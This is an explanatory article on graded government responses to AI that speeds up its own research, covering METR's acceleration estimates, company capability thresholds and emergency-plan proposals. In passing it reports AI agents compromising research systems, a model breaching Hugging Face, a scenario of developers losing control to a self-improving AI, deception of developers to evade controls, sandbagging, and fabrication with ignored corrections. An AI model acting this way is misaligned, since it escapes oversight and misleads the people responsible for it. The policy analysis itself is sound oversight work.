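# Graded government responses to AI that speeds up its own development

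## What governments would be responding to, and the parts of a graded response

A graded response to AI self-acceleration is a set of government measures, ranging from mild to severe, in which each step requires stronger evidence or greater danger than the one before. Self-acceleration, also called recursive self-improvement, is AI progress speeding up because AI systems do AI research. The set of measures is called an escalation ladder, and each level is a rung.

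The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote about this kind of "intelligence explosion" in 1964, but governments had little reason to plan for one until recently. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" (deliberately limit the speed of) automated AI development.

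Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI systems do most of the work. Some writers use the term more loosely. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies it to any use of AI that speeds up the research. Every leading company already meets the loose definition, so a government that wants to act on automation has to say how much automation counts.

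### How AI could speed up AI research, and why it might not

Building an advanced model takes engineering (writing code, running experiments, fixing crashed training runs) and research judgement (deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean). AI systems took over much of the engineering first. Self-acceleration would be a loop in which a better model does more of the work, so the next model arrives sooner and does even more. In the most extreme case, a system would design and build its own successor without help.

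Partial automation can change the overall pace very little. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the tasks almost instantly and people still do the rest, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of at most $1/(1-f)$, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Automating half the tasks doubles the speed at best, because the other half takes as long as before. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one such case, in which Claude produces so much code that human review of it has become a bottleneck.

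In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated how much this increased research output. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI and the other half has not sped up, a standard economic production function implies that each researcher's output rose by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is closer to 2.5, because AI helps most with the least important code and some of the extra lines are padding.

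Researchers also need compute, the processing power they use to test ideas, and faster coding does not supply more of it. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the speed of research rises with labour to the power 0.55. Under that rule, the gain of 2.8 from eight times as much code shrinks to about 1.8. Doubling the overall pace of research would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive.

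Data could be another brake. AI learns fastest on tasks with checkable answers, and much of research has none.

### Whether progress is speeding up

The best-known measure is METR's trend in task length. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. IFP reports that this length has doubled about every seven months, while Anthropic reports a recent doubling time of about four months. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks two years later. The trend measures what models can do, so forecasting automation from it requires further assumptions.

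METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, makes such a forecast. It projects growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency rather than in task length, which Kwa thinks is too poorly defined. It starts from a guess that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, and in the median run that share passes 99% in 2032. Kwa made some cautious assumptions, such as that AI never reaches 100%, and puts little weight on the exact year, but found that the date moves past 2036 only if the values for both diminishing returns and the speed of automation are pessimistic.

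Automating 99% of research would speed it up less than a hundredfold. In Kwa's model, it concentrates a hundred times as much human labour on the remaining tasks, but extra labour brings diminishing returns. With a labour exponent of 0.25, which is within the model's range, output rises only about threefold for the same compute. If AI instead let each researcher think and work a hundred times faster, output would rise nearly thirteenfold with Greenblatt's exponent. Much of the disagreement about self-acceleration comes from modelling choices such as whether AI concentrates labour on fewer tasks or speeds up each researcher.

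Company figures show that AI developers use AI heavily in their research, but more for some kinds of work than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) counts 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organisation, so AI already does most of the work there, measured by hours. But very little of the agents' output is high-level planning, and people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a great deal.

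As of August 2026, the general trend did not show AI speeding up its own development. IFP reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found no recent speed-up in its benchmarks, while Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend line. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration to 2024 and links it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So a steeper trend line does not establish that AI labour caused the acceleration.

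The newest evidence is stronger and comes from inside one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of running the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

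METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration, the Associated Press reported (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

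Epoch AI's result and METR's can both be right, because an August reading of an index of many developers' released models could easily miss a change at one company whose best models were still internal. The harder problem for a government is that little of METR's case is public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders have one benchmark series and must take METR's word for the rest.

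Independent checks are also getting harder. METR (2026) reported in February that its productivity trials had become unreliable, partly because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI.

The doubling, if it holds, implies that AI has multiplied researchers' labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that because labour is one input among several, AI must multiply it by something like four to nine to double the overall pace. Cotra puts the multiple needed today at perhaps ten, since each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Kwa's figure of 2.5 in July covered coding help alone. Either AI's help grew enormously within months and spread well beyond code, or one of the two estimates is badly off, and the published data are not enough to establish which.

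### Why more data may not settle the matter

The CSET workshop, held in July 2025, brought together people from AI companies, government and universities who had different views of how automating AI research would affect progress. In one view, each gain in automation speeds up the next and progress explodes. In another, the same feedback loop exists, but progress slows because each round of research yields too little to drive the next. Some participants expected the tasks AI cannot do to limit overall progress, as Amdahl's law suggests. Others expected researchers to keep discovering new kinds of work that only people can do.

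Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain contrary evidence in a way that fits their view. When models fail at a task, those who expect slow progress cite the failure as support, while those who expect fast progress blame the software around the model and say it will soon improve. When AI takes over a new set of tasks, people who expect fast progress see momentum, and sceptics see the easy tasks running out. The workshop concluded that an extreme acceleration may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out.

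METR's finding is consistent with the sceptics' view, because it covers well-specified tasks, which they would expect AI to speed up just before progress stalls. Better measurement still helps by narrowing the disagreement about how fast AI is advancing and why. But a government that waits for experts to agree may not act until the acceleration has already happened.

### The five parts of a rung

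Each level of a graded response needs five parts. OpenAI applied a small version of such a response to itself in July 2026, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, and the episode shows what each part does.

| Part | What it settles | OpenAI's training pause, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The finding or event that permits or requires the rung | The discovery that agents had compromised research systems |
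| Measure | What has to stop or change | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models meant for release |
| Authority | Who may order it | The company itself |
| Duration | How long it lasts | Two weeks |
| Exit criterion | The condition for easing or lifting it | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |

The wording of a measure matters because a restriction that names one class of models may mostly move the work to others. On August 7, OpenAI put extra restrictions on a single class of models, Astra. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra training and experiments fell by 59%, but use by other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop.

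Proposals often supply some of the parts and leave out others. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines two levels of automation but says they are "communication tools, not triggers for action." Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A government usually needs a statute to settle who adjudicates, whereas a company can quickly decide that for itself.

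### The usual rungs

From mildest to most severe, the measures that recur are these:

1. Enhanced monitoring: companies give the government regular figures on how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving. It addresses plain ignorance, since most such information now comes from voluntary and patchy disclosures, and METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.
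2. Compute reporting: companies declare how much processing power they hold and what they use it for. It addresses ignorance of scale, because a company with more compute can run more AI researchers at once.
3. Resident evaluators: government testers work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. They address dangers that arise in internal deployment, a company's use of its own models, which tests before public release would catch too late.
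4. Stop orders: the government halts the development, use or release of a particular model for a short time. These address imminent harm from that model.
5. A mandatory pause: the government halts a defined class of automated AI research at every covered developer. It addresses harm from speed itself, when capabilities outrun the people trying to oversee them and no single model is to blame.
6. Convening other states: the government seeks matching limits from allies and rivals. It addresses the danger that whoever keeps going takes the lead.

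The order is approximate. Talks with other states take so long that a government might sensibly start them while still at the first step.

### Why grade a response, and what could defeat it

A graded response makes sense because the evidence is consistent with a wide range of acceleration. If Anthropic's true acceleration is 1.1 times, a national pause would give up medical and economic benefits for very little in return. If it is 2.9 times and rising, a reporting rule would be too weak. Monitoring and resident evaluators cost much less than a pause, and they provide the information governments need to judge whether a pause is necessary.

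IFP also argues that public alarm after a serious incident could push governments into crude measures, citing a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. Steps that officials have worked out beforehand make such measures less likely. IFP therefore favours "if-then" commitments, in which limits take effect only once research crosses a threshold that analysts have carefully set.

The main objection to a graded response is that AI development could accelerate too quickly for governments to respond step by step. Clymer and colleagues use the term "adaptation lag" for safety measures and government falling behind capabilities that change too quickly. They think it is possible, though highly uncertain, that AI agents will at some point improve themselves to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, while most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts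 of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress happen within months. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation from METR's November finding leads to superintelligence within a year if the gains compound.

Measurement takes time. Twelve weeks passed between the start of METR's work at Anthropic and publication. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, that period would bring advances that used to take nearly six months. Toner and colleagues also warn that signs of AI taking over the most senior research tasks may appear only shortly before full automation, so a response triggered by those signs would come late.

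The strength of the objection depends on whether the gains compound, which the CSET workshop could not resolve, and on how the graded response is designed. The objection is strongest against a plan that makes officials try each step before the next, or that leaves them to ask the legislature for powers after warning signs appear. A plan can instead let officials skip to a later step when the evidence is strong, and Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly. Neither provision helps if the acceleration happens inside a company where nobody in government can see it, which is a strong reason to put the monitoring steps in place before people agree that they are needed.

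## Emergency plans published from 2023 to 2025

Plans for an AI emergency began to appear soon after the US government started collecting information about advanced AI. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies that trained models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to disclose their plans to the government and share the results of safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order did not require companies to run any particular test. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. While the order was in force, three groups worked out what the government might do if a warning came.

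### The Gladstone action plan

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, wrote the first of these plans for review by the US State Department, with a notice that the views were not the department's. Their company, Gladstone AI, spent a year on it and consulted about 200 people from governments, cloud providers, safety organisations and AI labs. Claims Journal (2024) quotes the sequence of steps:

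1. Set up interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI.
2. Use the time gained to develop basic oversight and build up the government's own capacity.
3. Move to a legal regime for AI development under a new regulatory agency.
4. Extend that regime to other countries.

This sequence is closer to a schedule than to an escalation ladder. Each step prepares for the next, and none depends on a finding about what AI can do, so AI speeding up its own development does not trigger any of them. Leaving other countries until the last step makes sense only if the danger builds slowly.

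### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, drafted a law to match one part of the Gladstone plan, its fourth "line of effort". The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) never became law, but it is a detailed early example of emergency powers over AI. The blogger Zvi, in *RTFB*, went through it section by section. A new federal agency would sort AI systems into four levels of concern:

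| Level of concern | Which systems | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At first, those trained with less than $10^{24}$ FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium | At first, those trained with at least $10^{24}$ FLOP that do not belong in a higher level | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop training and report if the system scores 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or near the frontier | Get separate permits for the hardware, the training, the model's weights (its learned parameters) and its deployment |
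| Extremely high | For the agency to define within a year | Meet deployment rules that the agency would have 30 months to write |

Under the 80% rule, training would stop automatically, without an official's decision. There was no such rule for self-acceleration. Officials would consider the danger that a system could itself advance AI capabilities as one of several factors before granting a deployment permit. That review might come too late, because the acceleration could begin before the model's release.

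The bill also let the President declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security. The emergency would end within a year, even if the danger had not passed, unless Congress extended it. The President could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware, impose a general moratorium on frontier AI, or take other steps needed against an imminent major risk. Defying an emergency order would be a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

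Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional system of prior restraint. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, writing in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, objected that officials could seize and destroy hardware and software, and that the head of the agency could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months without anyone else's approval. CAIP's director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved them. Both figures could be right if six months was the maximum and the agency head could act alone for only the first two.

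Zvi disliked several of the bill's provisions but defended its emergency powers by asking what critics would want a President to do about an imminent threat from an AI system. Zvi thought it absurd to wait for Congress to pass a law, and preferred a written power to one improvised by a President. That is a good argument for some emergency power, but not for one this broad. A power to stop a single model would cover many of the same cases with far less room for abuse, although it would not help if the danger came from the speed of the whole industry.

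Another problem was that the compute tiers could cover too many systems. CAIP's threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP was a hundred times lower than the one in Biden's order six months earlier, and Zvi thought it was too low. As hardware improved, a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary systems, but the agency would have to check each year only that its thresholds for high concern were adequate, not that they were still necessary.

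A fixed compute threshold can also miss dangerous systems. Automated AI research is meant to find more efficient training methods, which would let a model reach the same abilities with less compute. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers "effective compute", which counts gains in efficiency as well as raw processing power. In 2025, OpenAI's policy already called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's when it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's when it rose sixfold.

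### Wasil and colleagues on federal preparedness

Of the plans from 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) came closest to treating self-acceleration as an emergency in its own right. It tested the federal government against three hypothetical crises. In the first, an AI speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of it. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and users get around the safeguards against making biological weapons.

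In that scenario, a company's previous model made the company's research two to three times as fast, and early estimates suggest the new one will make it ten times as fast. The safety team asks for a slowdown. Managers refuse because they expect a less careful rival to build the same thing. Thousands of experiments follow, and fewer and fewer researchers understand them. Within a few days to a few months, the system is far more intelligent than the best human scientists, and earlier versions of it have designed most of the controls on it.

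METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. That would put Anthropic roughly where the imagined company in the scenario stood one model generation before its emergency. The scenario is only an illustration, and the paper does not propose a tenfold speed-up, or any other figure, as a threshold.

Wasil and colleagues fear that people could lose control of AI, and they want the government to act before that happens, at the first signs that AI development is accelerating into an "intelligence explosion". In the first 48 hours, officials would halt development of the system, secure its weights and call together AI and national security experts.

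Under the plan, the government would probably nationalise advanced AI development over the following weeks to years and seek a verifiable agreement with China. If no agreement was possible, it might run a national project and limit China's access to compute. The plan includes very few steps between the two-day response and nationalisation, so it offers little guidance to a government facing a twofold acceleration, or a tenfold one that it only half believed.

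The more lasting part of the study is its account of how a warning could get lost. Under Biden's order, a company that noticed worrying research abilities in a model halfway through training did not have to report them unless they had turned up in a formal safety test. A junior official who heard of them might not know whom to tell. A senior official might dismiss the report because skill at AI research sounds less dangerous than skill at making pathogens. Even if the warning reached the right people, they would have few plans to follow and perhaps only days to act.

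Most of the ten recommendations address one of these failures. To detect danger sooner, officials would regularly interview staff at AI companies, run a hotline staffed by specialists, and use resident evaluators, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. A dedicated office would pass warnings to the President's advisers. Written plans, tested in regular drills, would set out triggers, each agency's duties and the people to call.

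The paper argues that a government can invest in preparedness without affecting innovation. That is fair for interviews and drills, but not for halting a model or nationalising an industry. The paper also does not specify what legal power would support the halt. It suggests that the government may need certain things before an emergency starts, such as the locations of major data centres and the ability to shut one down quickly.

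### Severity levels and who acts at each

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommended that developers write escalation procedures and prepare containment measures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and track compute.

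Other authors proposed severity scales. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control by how badly an event affects people, how many it affects and how hard it is to interrupt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) later made its main distinction between cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible.

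Damage-based scales like these do not fit self-acceleration well. A company whose research is going ten times faster has not yet hurt anyone, so they would put it at the bottom, even though Wasil and colleagues would want the government to step in at that point. Warning levels suit the problem better because they can rise before any harm occurs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has five levels, starting from normal operation with no warning signs, but they track loss of control rather than the speed of research.

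China already has an emergency system that AI could fit into. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services that define four levels of incident severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

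*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend this system to catastrophic risks. In the first two phases, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at each capability threshold. In an emergency, the developer would restrict or withdraw the model, including for its own staff, and report to the authorities. Compute providers could cut off the hardware that a runaway system needs to spread. The proposal assigns these jobs by phase, not severity, so it does not specify when the state should take over from the company.

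Zhang and colleagues generally treat two things as emergencies: a weapon of mass destruction made with AI's help, and loss of control over AI. They treat self-acceleration as a warning sign of another harm, and cover it through the thresholds that companies such as OpenAI set for AI's ability to do AI research.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a US plan, has the same limitation. It would require a developer to make a formal case that its model does not endanger national security, and to tell the government within 24 hours of discovering anything that weakens a claim in that case. The government could then coordinate containment. A sudden acceleration would have to be reported only if it contradicted one of the developer's claims, for instance that the model could not do AI research without supervision.

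Hastings-Woodhouse is the most exact about who acts, because her report imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI (AI that matches people at all mental tasks). Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run through a single contact person, and the President could stop one too. The longer a halt lasted, the more senior the approval it would need:

- For example, within an hour the staff who called the halt might have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams.
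- Within several more hours, a credible threat would go to the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch.
- If nobody could resolve the concern lower down, the board would decide whether to extend the halt or resume training.

Training could resume only after the technical team had made an evidence-based argument that it was safe. The design also addresses self-acceleration specifically. The board would limit the authority of AI systems that do research, and oversight would increase as those systems sped the work up.

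An insider who claims to be worried about safety could sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of that risk because senior staff would soon review every halt. A bigger difficulty is that the scheme depends on the government owning the project, so a regulator dealing with a private company would need a law before it could copy most of the scheme.

### What lawmakers took up and what they dropped

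Reporting was the first part to become law. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. California's emergency services office (Cal OES) also receives periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from companies' internal use of their models, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries partly close the detection gap that Wasil and colleagues described, because they cover unreleased models.

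CAIP's tiers sorted AI systems, but at least one later bill also sorts companies. *The Frontier Act*, a US House bill from the office of Rep. Trahan, singles out "very large" developers for assessment and defines AI spending. It would license the independent organisations that carry out the assessments, whereas CAIP's 2024 permits were for hardware and models. It defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and similar harms, so self-acceleration is again treated as a route to harm rather than a trigger. Federal bills in 2026 brought back emergency orders, but mainly to stop particular models rather than the whole industry.

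Drills did not require new laws. RAND has run exercises in which participants play the senior US officials who advise the President during an AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members.

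## Developers' own capability thresholds as the first step

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for how much automation of AI research would warrant stronger safeguards. A government could use these thresholds as its first trigger instead of inventing one. The thresholds are part of voluntary policies, but California and New York already attach legal duties to such policies.

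### The if-then idea

An if-then commitment is a company's promise to put certain safeguards in place, or stop, if a model gains a certain ability. In 2023, METR proposed that AI companies adopt such policies, and Anthropic piloted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies.

People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who thinks AI will never automate research gives up little by promising to act if it does. IFP applies this reasoning to the dispute over pacing, which it attributes partly to different predictions about how much automation is possible. Concrete thresholds might therefore let the two sides compromise.

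According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without such safeguards. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development.

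### What the three thresholds cover

The current wording of the thresholds is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025; and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in April 2026. The Google DeepMind levels below follow that framework's September 2025 wording.

| Policy | What crosses the threshold | What follows |
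|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security projects, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests, and public risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
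| OpenAI, Critical | A model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | Tighter security for model weights, and a safety case at the advanced levels |

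A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025), which already reviewed safety cases before public launches, extended the practice to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced research abilities.

Anthropic's threshold requires the rate of progress itself to double, so making researchers twice as productive would not be enough. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for 81-fold growth. The new rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

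In July, Anthropic specified that its threshold is not met if AI makes research much faster but other constraints keep the overall pace of progress steady. This applies even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway loop, and a steady pace is weak evidence of one. But under this rule, a company could automate most of its research without crossing the threshold, and then speed up suddenly when the other constraints ease.

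METR's estimate for Anthropic falls just short of the doubling test, by less than the estimate's margin of error. METR tentatively thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, which would satisfy the other half of the test. Meeting the test may therefore depend on whether progress on well-specified tasks counts as progress in AI capabilities overall. A doubling would still be far from OpenAI's Critical level, which requires progress to be about five times as fast.

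### How the companies test for them

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of its tests of autonomous work. The company conceded that month that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

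The same problem had grown by August. According to Webull, Anthropic reported that its models did not meet the threshold and that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident in these conclusions than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. Staff also collect examples of models falling short of human researchers. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 lists fabrication and ignored corrections. Such examples show that a model cannot replace a whole research team but reveal little about how much faster the team works with it.

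When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its account of the model's testing named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but none for self-improvement, according to the essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. Google DeepMind also relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability, according to a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

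### Whether crossing a threshold stops anything

Once it crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If competitors are close and careless about the risk, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause, although this is when a government would most want one.

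OpenAI's Critical level calls for a halt, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

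OpenAI has used the Critical level once, for cyberattacks rather than AI research. On August 7, 2026, it concluded, and told the public, that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the restrictions that followed. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical level.

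OpenAI therefore acted 25 days before it was sure. A government could do the same by making "we cannot rule it out" enough to trigger a notice, and requiring a firmer finding for stronger measures. OpenAI continued developing Astra under stronger safeguards and set out its release plans in the September announcement, so a Critical rating is more a requirement for protection than a ban.

### How a government can attach duties to a private threshold

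From lightest to heaviest, a law could do four things with a company's threshold:

1. Require the company to publish its policy, so that outsiders know what it has promised.
2. Require it to notify an agency when a model crosses the threshold, or when the company can no longer rule that out.
3. Make the promised safeguards binding, with penalties for a company that breaks its own policy.
4. Move the company automatically to a higher rung, for example by admitting resident evaluators.

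California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California lets companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it.

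Both laws reach internal deployment through the framework, which has to cover how the company decides to use its own models. California also receives the periodic summaries of risk from internal use. Three omissions matter for self-acceleration:

- Neither law sets a level of research automation that a company must report. Both define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage.
- A developer owes a transparency report on a new model only when it deploys the model. One that stays inside the company to do research needs none.
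- Most reportable incidents require actual harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, so a model that openly does what researchers ask can speed up their work tenfold without causing an incident.

Singer and colleagues list recursive self-improvement among the problems California has yet to address.

A law that binds companies to their published frameworks may also miss their AI research thresholds unless it names them, because those thresholds can be in a different document from the one written to comply with the law. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its risk tiers cover cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has no tier for self-improvement, although the loss-of-control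 tier may partly cover it. Anthropic also handles SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework.

The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would come closer to the second option. It would make a model's unprompted ability to accelerate AI research reportable, even if no one had been hurt. How much the Act covers would depend on what counts as unprompted. A model that starts improving its own training without instructions would clearly count. But today's acceleration comes mostly from researchers who ask models for help, and a narrow reading would exclude nearly all of it.

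Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft from Reps. Obernolte and Trahan that would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the greatest effect on laws like SB 53 and RAISE. In exchange, developers would report incidents to CAISI, including some events that had not yet caused harm. None of these measures includes the fourth option.

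### From an internal test to a government notice

A hypothetical case shows how these rules would fit together. In March 2027, a company in California gives an unreleased model a week on a research cluster and tells it to make training more efficient. The model finds a method that cuts the compute needed to train the next model by a third.

1. The research team records the result. The warning could stall here if nobody ran the test because nobody expected the model to be that good. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 because it had underestimated the model, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.
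2. Safety staff compare the result with the company's threshold. One good method does not prove that progress has doubled, so they wait for more data. The company has also bought more chips, which makes the cause harder to establish. This step could take months.
3. Executives receive the finding and decide. They can accept it, ask for more tests or conclude that the threshold was never meant to cover such a case.
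4. The executives accept that the model poses much greater research risks than earlier ones. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the company then has 30 days to publish an analysis. The clock starts with the executives' decision, so any delay in the first three steps is free.
5. Lawyers check whether the company must tell a government. Nobody has been hurt and the model deceived no one, so there is no critical safety incident in California or New York. The result may appear in California's next periodic summary if the company thinks it bears on catastrophic risk. If the AI Incident Reporting Act had passed, the lawyers could argue that the model did only what staff told it to do.
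6. A state emergency official reads a short account of a new training method. SB 53 gives that official no power to slow the work, and the news reaches federal experts only if the official sees why it matters and knows whom to call.

The case could stall at any step, and the company controls the first five. Requiring the company to notify the government when it is unsure whether a doubling has occurred would help most at the second step, because staff would not have to prove the doubling first.

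### Whether the government should rely on company thresholds

One reason to link government duties to companies' own thresholds is that companies can see evidence that outsiders can't. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). No outside test of public models could have revealed what that model did for Anthropic's research. Companies also already have tests and staff, so a duty to notify the government could start quickly, whereas an agency that wrote its own thresholds might need years. A company can also update its threshold within weeks when a test stops being useful.

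But that flexibility also lets companies move their thresholds. Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. It explained both changes, and both fixed real ambiguities. Still, Zvi expects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that any leading company would change its threshold or find a way around it if a seemingly harmless model crossed it. Legal duties tied to these thresholds would give companies more reason to do so, since they could avoid the duties by setting a higher threshold, a vaguer one or none.

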